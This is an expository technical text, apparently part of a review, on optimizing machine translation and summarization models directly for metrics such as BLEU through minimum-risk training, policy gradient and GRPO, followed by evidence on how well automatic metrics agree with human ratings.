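The search is exact only along a single line and only for the candidates on the lists. *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chung and Galley, 2012) describes the list as an incomplete surrogate for the full search space. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to lattices, compact graphs that hold many more candidates. The order of the line searches also matters, because a series of them can get stuck at a poor solution. *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* (Cer, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) reports that a randomized search gained 0.98 BLEU on one test set and 0.61 on another.

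The method doesn't work for neural networks, because they have millions of weights and a candidate's score is not a linear function of any of them.

### Minimum-risk training

*Minimum-risk training* minimizes the expected metric loss over outputs the model itself produces. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it from statistical systems to neural ones. For sources $x_s$ with references $y^*_s$, the risk is

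$$R(\theta) = \sum_s \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x_s)\,\Delta(y, y^*_s)$$

where $\Delta$ is a loss such as minus the sentence's BLEU score, with smoothing. The loss of a given output is a fixed number, and only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the risk has a derivative even though BLEU has none. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are $-1.0$, $-0.3$ and $-0.5$. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of $-0.50$. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to $-0.83$.

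The inner sum runs over every possible sentence, which is far too many. Shen and colleagues instead drew up to 100 translations from the model, removed duplicates, added the reference and treated this subset $S$ as if it were everything. Within it, they used the probabilities

$$Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The sharpness parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the most probable candidates dominate. Probabilities of whole sentences differ so much that with $\alpha = 1$ a single candidate would often take nearly all the weight. Shen and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0.005$. BLEU was much lower at 0.1 and also lower at 0.0001. At 0.005, a candidate that is $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as probable as another gets only 1.1 times its weight.

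The gradient for one source sentence is

$$\nabla \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\Big[\Delta(y) - \sum_{y' \in S} Q(y')\Delta(y')\Big]\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The bracket compares a candidate's loss with the subset's average. Training makes the candidate more probable if its loss is below that average and less probable if its loss is above it.

Shen and colleagues took a Chinese–English network that they had trained on likelihood and then optimized the metric directly, which gained between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU on five test sets. The extra computation was modest, as they could process 13,000 batches an hour, compared with 20,000 for likelihood training.

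### Policy gradient and the choice of baseline

Reinforcement learning offers another way to estimate the same derivative. Let $r(y)$ be the metric score of an output, now called its reward. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla P_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program can therefore sample a single output, score it and take a step along $r(y)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$. On average, this step follows the gradient of the expected score. The update is equivalent to likelihood training on the model's own output, weighted by the score. This *policy gradient* method is called REINFORCE.

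Single steps are very noisy, however. BLEU is never negative, so the step makes even a terrible output more probable, and the error cancels only over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ and use $(r(y)-b)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why this leaves the average step unchanged:

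$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on the sampled output.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato and colleagues used a small linear model to predict the baseline reward from the network's internal state at each word. They could not get REINFORCE to work from random weights, because a network that picks among 10,000 words at random almost never produces text that earns a high reward. Their method, MIXER, starts with likelihood training, then uses the reward to train the network on only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extends this stretch backward until it covers the whole sentence. ROUGE-2 for news headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU for German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7.

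Rennie and colleagues removed the need for a learned baseline. Their *self-critical* method uses the score of the model's own greedy output $\hat y$, which it writes by taking the most probable word at every step:

$$\big(r(y) - r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A sample becomes more probable only if it scores higher than what the system would write in actual use. On a standard set of captioned photographs, CIDEr rose from 90.9 after likelihood training to 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER. When Rennie and colleagues did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, much of the gain came from trivial fragments such as "with a". Counting the marker lowered the score of unfinished captions and solved the problem.

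The baseline can also come from other sampled outputs instead of the greedy one. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) sampled five captions for each image and used the average score of the other four as the baseline for each. This made the gradients less noisy and removed the need to generate a greedy caption. With one network, the gain in CIDEr was small but consistent, from 127.3 to 127.9 on average over five runs. With a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the gain was 3.0 points.

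### Group relative policy optimization

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now a common way to train large language models by reinforcement learning. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used it for translation into languages with little training data. For each source, the program draws a group of $G$ outputs, eight in their case, and turns each reward into an *advantage*:

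$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numerator is equivalent to subtracting Luo's baseline, up to a constant factor. Subtracting the mean of the whole group gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the others.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each source, so a source whose eight translations score between 0.50 and 0.51 has advantages about as large as one whose translations score between 0.2 and 0.8. This gives extra weight to sources whose translations have nearly equal scores, and GRPO therefore no longer follows the gradient of the average score exactly.

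Let $\rho_k = P_\theta(y_k \mid x)/P_{\mathrm{old}}(y_k \mid x)$ be the output's current probability divided by its probability when the program drew it. GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0)\right]$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_k$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so once a good output has become 20% more probable, this term does not reward further increases until the program draws new samples. The other term, with $\beta = 0.01$, penalizes moving away from a fixed earlier model $P_0$, usually the one at the start of this training. This limits the optimization pressure but lowers the reward somewhat.

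### One update by hand

Take the reference "the meeting was not cancelled by the board" again, and suppose the program draws these three outputs:

- A: "the meeting was cancelled by the board"
- B: "the board did not call off the meeting"
- C: "the meeting was not called off by the board"

The reward is GLEU, the sentence-level substitute for BLEU. A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.27, as before. C shares 16 n-grams with the reference, as many as A, but contains 30 in total, so it scores 16/30, or 0.53. The table gives the number by which each method multiplies $\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, assuming the model's greedy output is A.

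| Output | No baseline | Greedy baseline | Mean of the other two | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | +0.62 | 0 | +0.21 | +0.97 |
| B (correct) | +0.27 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −1.38 |
| C (correct) | +0.53 | −0.08 | +0.09 | +0.41 |

Without a baseline, the step raises the probability of all three outputs. With the greedy baseline, it lowers the probability of both correct translations, because they score lower than the false sentence that the model already produces by greedy decoding.

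To carry out the GRPO update, suppose that these three sentences are the only possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. The model computes them with a softmax, which exponentiates one adjustable number $s_j$ per sentence and divides by the total. The derivative of $\log P(y_k)$ with respect to $s_j$ is $1-P(y_j)$ if $j=k$ and $-P(y_j)$ otherwise. Since the three advantages add up to zero, the terms with $P(y_j)$ cancel, and the gradient for each $s_j$ is simply $A_j/3$. (Nothing has moved yet, so the clipping and the penalty have no effect.)

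With a step size of 1, the numbers change by +0.32 for A, −0.46 for B and +0.14 for C. The new probabilities are 0.59, 0.11 and 0.30. The probability of C hardly changes despite its positive advantage, because A's number rises more. The update raises the expected GLEU from 0.52 to 0.55, as intended, but it also makes the model more likely to write the false sentence.

### Mixing the metric with likelihood

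Many systems combine the two kinds of training. In general form, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}}(\theta) = \gamma\,L(\theta) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]$$

where $L$ is the likelihood loss and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues used a mix of this kind to stabilize the training of Google's translation system. Summarization researchers also used it to keep the text readable, according to the survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018).

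In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tried six values of $\gamma$ on three translation tasks and found that 0.3 worked best. For Chinese–English, likelihood training alone gave 24.29 BLEU, reinforcement learning with $\gamma=0$ gave 24.72, and mixing the two gave 25.04. Choosing the outputs to score by random sampling beat beam search by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU, probably because beam search returns near-copies of one sentence, which leaves little to compare. A learned baseline made no difference, contrary to what Ranzato and colleagues had found. Wu, Tian and colleagues suggest that a strong model's samples are so alike that there is little noise for a baseline to remove.

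### Selection without training

An engineer can also optimize a metric without changing the model's weights. In *best-of-n* selection, the program draws $n$ outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. If ties are rare, the selected output scores higher, on average, than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of what the model might have written, which is 97% for $n=32$. Increasing $n$ raises the optimization pressure, but each further increase requires more samples.

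In actual use there is no reference, so best-of-n needs a metric that can score an output using only the source. Some learned metrics can do this, but BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr need a reference. Best-of-n can also produce training data. For comparison with GRPO, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on it with ordinary likelihood, as if it were a reference.

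*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* gets around the missing reference by letting the samples stand in for it. The program draws $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and returns

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

where $u$ is any metric that compares two texts. This is a practical version of the decoder that the guarantee for likelihood training assumed, with a few samples in place of the model's full distribution.

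The two rules can pick different sentences. Given the reference, best-of-3 selection by GLEU picks A from the three sentences above. When the program scores them against one another, A averages 0.32, B 0.25 and C 0.33, so it returns C, a correct translation that shares its sentence structure with A and some of its wording with B. The margin over A is tiny, and another set of samples could easily reverse it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100 samples require 4,950 comparisons, or twice as many if the order of the two texts matters.

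### Do the training methods optimize what they claim to?

When a model's BLEU score rises after training on BLEU, the cause could be something in the procedure other than optimizing BLEU. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) raised this possibility with a proof, a simulation and a control experiment.

The proof concerns minimum-risk training with a sampled subset. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and three outputs:

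| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Choshen and colleagues worked out every possible subset of two samples and averaged the gradients. From any positive starting value, training converges to $\theta \approx 0.295$. The renormalized probabilities $Q$ must add up to 1 within each subset, so the $Q$ of one output can rise only if that of another falls. Averaging over many subsets doesn't remove this distortion.

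So minimum-risk training with a subset does not maximize the expected reward. In this example, though, the expected reward where training settles is 0.5605, only 0.002 below the true optimum of 0.5625. The example proves that the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show that the difference matters for translation.

Their other argument applies to REINFORCE as well. A trained model gives most of its probability to a few words, so it samples little else. A better word further down the list can't earn a reward until the model samples it. Choshen and colleagues simulated a single choice among 30,715 word fragments, with starting probabilities from a real translation system. The right word had a reward of 2, the ten words the model initially scored highest had 1, and all others had 0. REINFORCE made the right word the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place.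 If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real system, when the reference word was not already in first place, it was fourth or lower about half the time.

The distribution does quickly become more peaked, even when the reward is uninformative. Suppose every output has a reward of 1 and one word has a probability of 0.9. In nine draws out of ten, the model picks that word, and its logit (its score before the softmax) rises by 0.1 times the step size. In the tenth, the logit falls by 0.9 times the step size. The average change is zero, but most individual steps raise the logit of the word that was already most likely.

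Choshen and colleagues took a likelihood-trained German–English system that scored 30.31 BLEU and trained it further in two separate runs, one with BLEU as the reward and one with a constant reward of 1. It reached 30.73 with the BLEU reward and 30.72 with the constant one, so the gain apparently did not come from rewarding BLEU.

Even a method that worked perfectly would produce a very peaked distribution, because expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of single outputs and is highest when all the weight is on the best one. A more peaked distribution is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. The constant-reward run is much stronger evidence, but it concerns a gain of only 0.4 BLEU.

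### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the control in a setting where the model had more to learn. They tested two systems on German–English translation of transcribed talks. One had already trained on such talks, and the other had trained on data from a different domain, the WMT15 translation contest. The table gives BLEU with beam search and the rise in the average probability of the most probable word.

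| Training on the talks | Same domain: BLEU | Rise in top probability | New domain: BLEU | Rise in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| Policy gradient, average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum-risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |

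In the new domain, the constant reward made the distribution more peaked than any other method did, but it didn't improve BLEU. At a tenth of the learning rate, the average gain was still only 0.09 points. Using BLEU as the reward raised the score by 2.3 points with the plain policy gradient and by 6.7 with minimum-risk training, and peakedness can't explain these gains.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked words can rise. Drawing more varied samples moved more of the reference words out of the lowest ranks. A baseline also helped, because it lets training lower the probability of a bad sample.

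The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. When the system had already trained on the same data, Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained at most about half a point, so the system had little left to learn from any reward. Even there, their constant reward added only 0.01 BLEU, compared with 0.41 for Choshen and colleagues. The data and implementations differed, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. A gain of a few tenths of a point after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the reward caused the improvement, while a gain of several points is much harder to attribute to anything else. Minimum-risk training did best in both settings, even though Choshen and colleagues proved that it does not maximize the expected reward.

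### What remains of the surrogate gap

These methods remove the mismatch between what training rewards and what the metric measures. In the captioning experiments, Rennie and colleagues trained systems separately on four metrics (CIDEr, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR), and the system trained on each metric scored highest on it. The gains can be specific to the metric used in training. Ranzato and colleagues' headline system scored 8.2 on BLEU after likelihood training, 9.3 when trained on BLEU, and 5.8 when trained on ROUGE.

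Optimizing the metric directly also removes much of the loss from decoding, because a model that has put all its probability on the output with the best expected score no longer needs a special decoder to find it. Before self-critical training, beam search improved the CIDEr score of Rennie and colleagues' simplest network from 90.9 to 94.0. Afterwards, greedy decoding and beam search both scored 106.3.

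Sampling causes part of the remaining gap. The program can score only the outputs the model generates, so nearly all these methods start from a likelihood-trained model and work best when good outputs are already fairly probable.

The sentence-level reward is another proxy for the metric. Och's line search could optimize BLEU over a whole development set, but the neural methods need a separate score for each output. Shen and colleagues saw the effect with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. Training on sentence-level TER gave a TER of 53.83 over the whole validation set, which was worse than the 53.48 from training on sentence-level BLEU.

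Raising the score on the training sentences is useful only if the gain carries over to new ones. Even Och's method, which tunes only a handful of weights, can overfit, and Cer and colleagues got significantly better results by regularizing it. The choice of data can matter more than the choice of objective. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted models to a new domain of talks, ordinary likelihood training on the references for the talks reached 29.38 BLEU, more than any method that used those references only to compute a reward.

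As likelihood-trained systems improved, the surrogate gap shrank. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concludes that reinforcement learning has difficulty improving on strong recent systems, particularly those that also learn from machine-translated text. Wu, Tian and colleagues improved on such a system, but only from 26.13 to 26.73 BLEU. That gain was less than a tenth of the largest one Shen and colleagues had reported two years earlier.

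## How well metrics track human judgment before anyone optimizes them

Training on a metric removes much of the surrogate gap, but a higher score is only useful if it corresponds to better text. Researchers check this by correlating metric scores with human ratings. BLEU often ranks two translation systems the same way people do, but it does so much less often for two individual sentences. The agreement also depends heavily on which systems are compared.

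### Whole systems and single outputs

In a *system-level* study, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over a whole test set. If $m_i$ and $h_i$ are the two averages for system $i$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Pearson's $r$ is 1 if plotting the systems' metric scores against their human scores gives points on a rising straight line, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship. Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ takes the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Many recent studies instead report *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in the same order. Without ties, it equals $(1+\tau)/2$.

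An *output-level* study computes these statistics over single translations or summaries. The results are usually much lower than in a system-level study, where averaging over a test set removes most of the metric's random error. Suppose the true quality of one system's sentences has a standard deviation of 1, and the metric equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. For single sentences, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or 0.32. Over 1,000 sentences, the error in the average shrinks to $3/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.1. If average quality varies across systems with a standard deviation of 0.3, the system-level correlation is about 0.95.

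Averaging scores only reduces errors that are independent from one sentence to the next. If a metric penalizes wording that a system uses often, the system's average score stays too low however large the test set is.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured the output-level correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings of summaries. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, in which five crowd workers had rated each summary for overall quality. Spearman's $\rho$ was 0.290 for ROUGE-1, 0.259 for ROUGE-2, 0.274 for ROUGE-L, and between 0.256 and 0.317 for versions of BLEU. Two metrics that compared neural representations of the texts did little better, at 0.312 and 0.329.

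They also counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked out as good met this definition. Barring ties, at most two summaries in five can qualify, so random picking would be right at most 40% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since some articles will have had fewer than two good summaries, but ROUGE-L can't have been far ahead of it.

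Böhm and colleagues argue that the low output-level correlation is the one that matters for training, because reinforcement learning rewards each summary individually. They add that a metric has to rank texts of every quality level and type, while a reward mainly has to separate the best outputs from the mediocre ones, which ROUGE does badly. Random errors would partly cancel over many training steps, as they do over many sentences, but consistent errors would not. A correlation of 0.27 doesn't show which kind of error is responsible.

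### Many sentences with one BLEU score

Some of BLEU's errors follow from its formula. Swapping the two halves of the false translation from the worked example, "the meeting was cancelled by the board", gives "cancelled by the board the meeting was". This still scores 0.52, because every run of words that matched the reference is intact.

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, counted how many such rearrangements a sentence allows. Cut the sentence wherever two neighboring words do not form a pair found in a reference. If the sentence has $k$ words and $b$ matching pairs, this leaves $k-b$ pieces. Moving the pieces around can't break any matching n-gram, since a matching n-gram contains only matching pairs. There are therefore

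$$(k-b)!$$

orderings that score at least as well as the original. One real translation in their data had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320 orderings. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken". For some longer sentences the number exceeded $10^{73}$, which requires about 55 movable pieces.

Words that match nothing in the references can also be replaced with any other unmatched words without changing the score. In the same translation, "when" and "taken" matched nothing, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would have produced the same score.

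Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed these variants artificially. Real systems seldom produce such scrambled sentences, and fewer orderings share the same BLEU score as translations get closer to a reference. The count proves that BLEU can give the same score to sentences of very different quality, but not that it misjudges the translations systems actually produce.

### Unusual systems in the sample

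In the 2005 machine translation evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across all seven entries, the squared correlation between BLEU and the adequacy ratings (how much of the meaning the translation conveyed) was 0.14. Without the entry the judges ranked first, it was 0.87.

That entry wasn't fully automatic, because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, built from the same parallel texts. To see whether the cause was the human help or just the difference in approach, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with a statistical system they had weakened by training it on 1/64 of the available data. The statistical system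 still had a slightly higher BLEU score, but three judges who rated 300 sentences scored Systran much higher. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU suits comparisons between similar systems and gradual changes to one system, but not comparisons between systems that work in very different ways.

An outlier system can also make a metric look better than it is. Suppose four systems have human and metric scores of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system at (−10, −10) raises the correlation to 0.95, although the metric still gives no information about how humans score the other four.

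Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose contests supply most of the data for validating translation metrics. They measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, relative to the typical distance, and removed systems beyond a fixed cutoff. They used only the human scores to decide which systems to remove, because a system on which the metric and the raters disagree is evidence against the metric and should stay in.

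| Language pair, 2019 | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-1 compares the meaning of the output with that of the reference, using word representations from a neural network. YiSi-2 compares the output with the source instead. For English–German, nearly all of YiSi-2's apparent accuracy came from giving a low score to one very bad system. For Gujarati–English, most metrics had scored the outlier system there too high, so removing it improved their correlation with human judgment.

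Earlier WMT results had suggested that metrics fail especially on the best systems, because correlations with human ratings among the top four were sometimes close to zero or negative. Mathur and colleagues think this may be mostly noise. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Any four systems of similar quality can produce such swings.

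They also compared differences in BLEU with raters' judgments for 1,362 pairs of systems. When the BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than 3 points, the raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Between 3 and 5 points, they found none in about a quarter. When BLEU showed no significant difference, the raters still preferred one system in half of the pairs. By that standard, the gain of 0.6 BLEU that Wu, Tian and colleagues got from reinforcement learning is very weak evidence of whether readers would notice an improvement.

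### Reiter's review

The NIST and WMT results come from a few contests. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers, using a fixed search and fixed criteria as medical reviewers do. Reiter borrowed a German medical institute's thresholds for judging surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as viral load that stand in for what patients care about, such as a longer life. Under these thresholds, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high and one from 0.70 to 0.85 is medium.

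Most system-level correlations for translation were medium or high. Output-level correlations for translation were poor, as were correlations at both levels for other kinds of text generation. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems weed out bad ideas quickly. It does not support using BLEU to judge individual texts, to evaluate systems outside translation, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

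Even within one task, the correlation varied widely. The ten WMT contests from 2007 to 2016 compared BLEU with human rankings of news translations between German and English. The correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German into English, and from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English into German. The mix of systems may partly explain this variation, since Mathur and colleagues point out that the earlier contests included strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. Whatever the cause, Reiter's practical point still holds, because the correlation in one contest was a poor guide to the correlation in the next.

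Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative. None tested systems on real users. In nearly all this evidence, human judgment therefore means ratings that people gave in an artificial setting, often for pay.

### What the reference contributes

BLEU measures similarity to a reference, so its accuracy also depends on how the reference is written. Human translators tend to follow the source's word order and word choice closely, which produces a style linguists call *translationese*. If the references are in translationese, a literal translation matches more of their n-grams than a natural-sounding one does.

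Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a network to make translations more natural. They translated millions of German sentences into English and back, and trained the network to recover the originals. They then ran the output of an English–German system through it. The WMT test sets of the time were half English sentences that people had translated into German and half German sentences that people had translated into English, so the German reference is a translation only in the first half. The table shows the results for the 2016 test set.

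| Original language | BLEU | Fluency, 5-point scale | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 29.9 → 35.7 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 95.6% → 98.4% |
| English | 38.2 → 32.2 | 4.49 → 4.59 | 94.4% → 95.0% |

Crowd workers rated the edited translations higher in both halves, but BLEU rose by almost 6 points in one and fell by 6 in the English half. That half resembles real use, where the program translates text that someone wrote in English, but its ratings improved only slightly. With a stronger translation system, the editing still lowered BLEU from 38.7 to 32.9, while fluency barely changed and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that the editing lowered BLEU by about 6 points without making the translations worse.

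If the style of the references causes the problem, rewriting them should help. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to paraphrase the WMT references as much as possible without changing the meaning, then recomputed BLEU for all 22 systems in the 2019 English–German contest. Kendall's $\tau$ between BLEU and the human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which amounts to about eight more correctly ordered pairs out of 231. This gain is more substantial than it sounds, because many of the pairs were easy to order, as the systems differed greatly in quality.

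Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less faithful to the source than the original references, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, yet the paraphrases made better references. Combining all four available references gave a $\tau$ of 0.75, lower than with the single paraphrased one. Freitag and colleagues explain that heavy paraphrases share few n-grams with typical output, so the standard references supply most of the matches and BLEU still scores translationese higher. In contrast, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did well with several references for chatbot answers. Extra references seem to help when they add variety that the outputs also have.

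The choice of reference translations can change which system a team builds. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) developed an English–German system twice, making each design decision with standard BLEU the first time and with BLEU on paraphrased references the second. For example, combining four models raised standard BLEU on the test set from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the paraphrased version from 13.6 to 13.3, so only the first system combined models. The first system scored higher on standard BLEU, with 45.0 to the second's 39.8, but professional linguists preferred the second. They rated its quality 4.72 out of 6, compared with 4.27 for the first, and found it more fluent in 63.8% of comparisons and the first more fluent in 27.2%.

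### Human ratings are measurements too

A low correlation can also result from poor human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate systems from the 2020 WMT contest using *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM. The translators labeled each error by category and severity instead of giving an overall impression. A minor error adds 1 point and a major one 5, while a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 and a passage too garbled to analyze adds 25. Lower scores are better. In the example of the cancelled meeting, a translator would presumably mark the missing "not" as a major error, so candidate A would get 5 points and candidate B, the correct paraphrase that scored zero on BLEU, would get 0.

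The professionals' rankings differed sharply from the official ones. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers who did the official rating had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation, with 3.62 points against 5.03 for the best machine (lower is better). The system the crowd workers had ranked second fell to ninth. For English–German, the official raters had ranked one of three human translations last of ten, while the professionals ranked all three above every machine.

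Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' rankings better than the official human scores did. Some of the disagreement between metrics and raters in older validation studies, which used ratings like the official ones, may therefore be the raters' error. Rater error could also make a metric look more accurate than it is, if the metric makes the same mistakes. For instance, untrained raters who see only the reference may, like a metric, favor translations that resemble it.

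MQM scores depend partly on how errors are weighted. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences among systems. Professional raters also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and notes that this is considerably better than with other rating methods.

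Disagreement of this size limits the correlation any metric can reach. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.4. A perfect metric would then correlate with a single rater at only $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63. With the average of $n$ raters, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\,n}{1+0.4\,(n-1)}}$$

which is 0.82 for three raters. An output-level correlation of 0.3 is still far below these limits, so rater noise can explain only part of it.

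High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. But none of the models Gehrmann prompted matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time. The two models may have agreed because they relied on the same features of the text.

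### Adequacy and fluency

Averaging more raters' scores wouldn't settle what a rating should measure. A translation can convey the meaning of the source in awkward language, or read well but get a fact wrong. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split the MQM errors from the 2023 and 2024 WMT contests into adequacy errors (failures of meaning) and fluency errors. In five data sets, the resulting scores favored different systems in 26% to 33% of pairs, so no single score could match both rankings for those pairs.

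The overall MQM score mostly follows adequacy. On average, it ordered 96% of pairs as adequacy did and 76% as fluency did. One reason is that errors are weighted by severity, and raters may consider a wrong meaning worse than an awkward phrase. The systems in these contests also differed more in adequacy than in fluency, so a metric that ignored fluency would score only slightly worse in validation.

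To test how much the second reason matters, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each sentence, the first artificial system took the most adequate translation that any real system had produced, the second took the next most adequate, and so on. They built another set the same way using fluency. No actual system would behave like this, but the mixture varies in both adequacy and fluency. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of some metrics against the overall MQM score, averaged over the five data sets.

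| Metric | Real systems | Rank of 13 | Artificial mixture | Rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 | 1 | 0.805 | 7 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.880 | 5 | 0.820 | 5 |
| MetricX, retrained on MQM only | 0.862 | 7 | 0.833 | 3 |
| COMET-22 | 0.850 | 8 | 0.800 | 8 |
| BLEU, averaged over sentences | 0.726 | 11 | 0.726 | 10 |

The learned metrics COMET, MetricX and the reference-free CometKiwi agreed with professional raters far more often than BLEU did. But the ranking among the learned metrics depended on which systems the researchers included, even though the sentences, translations and human annotations were the same.

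### The 2025 WMT results

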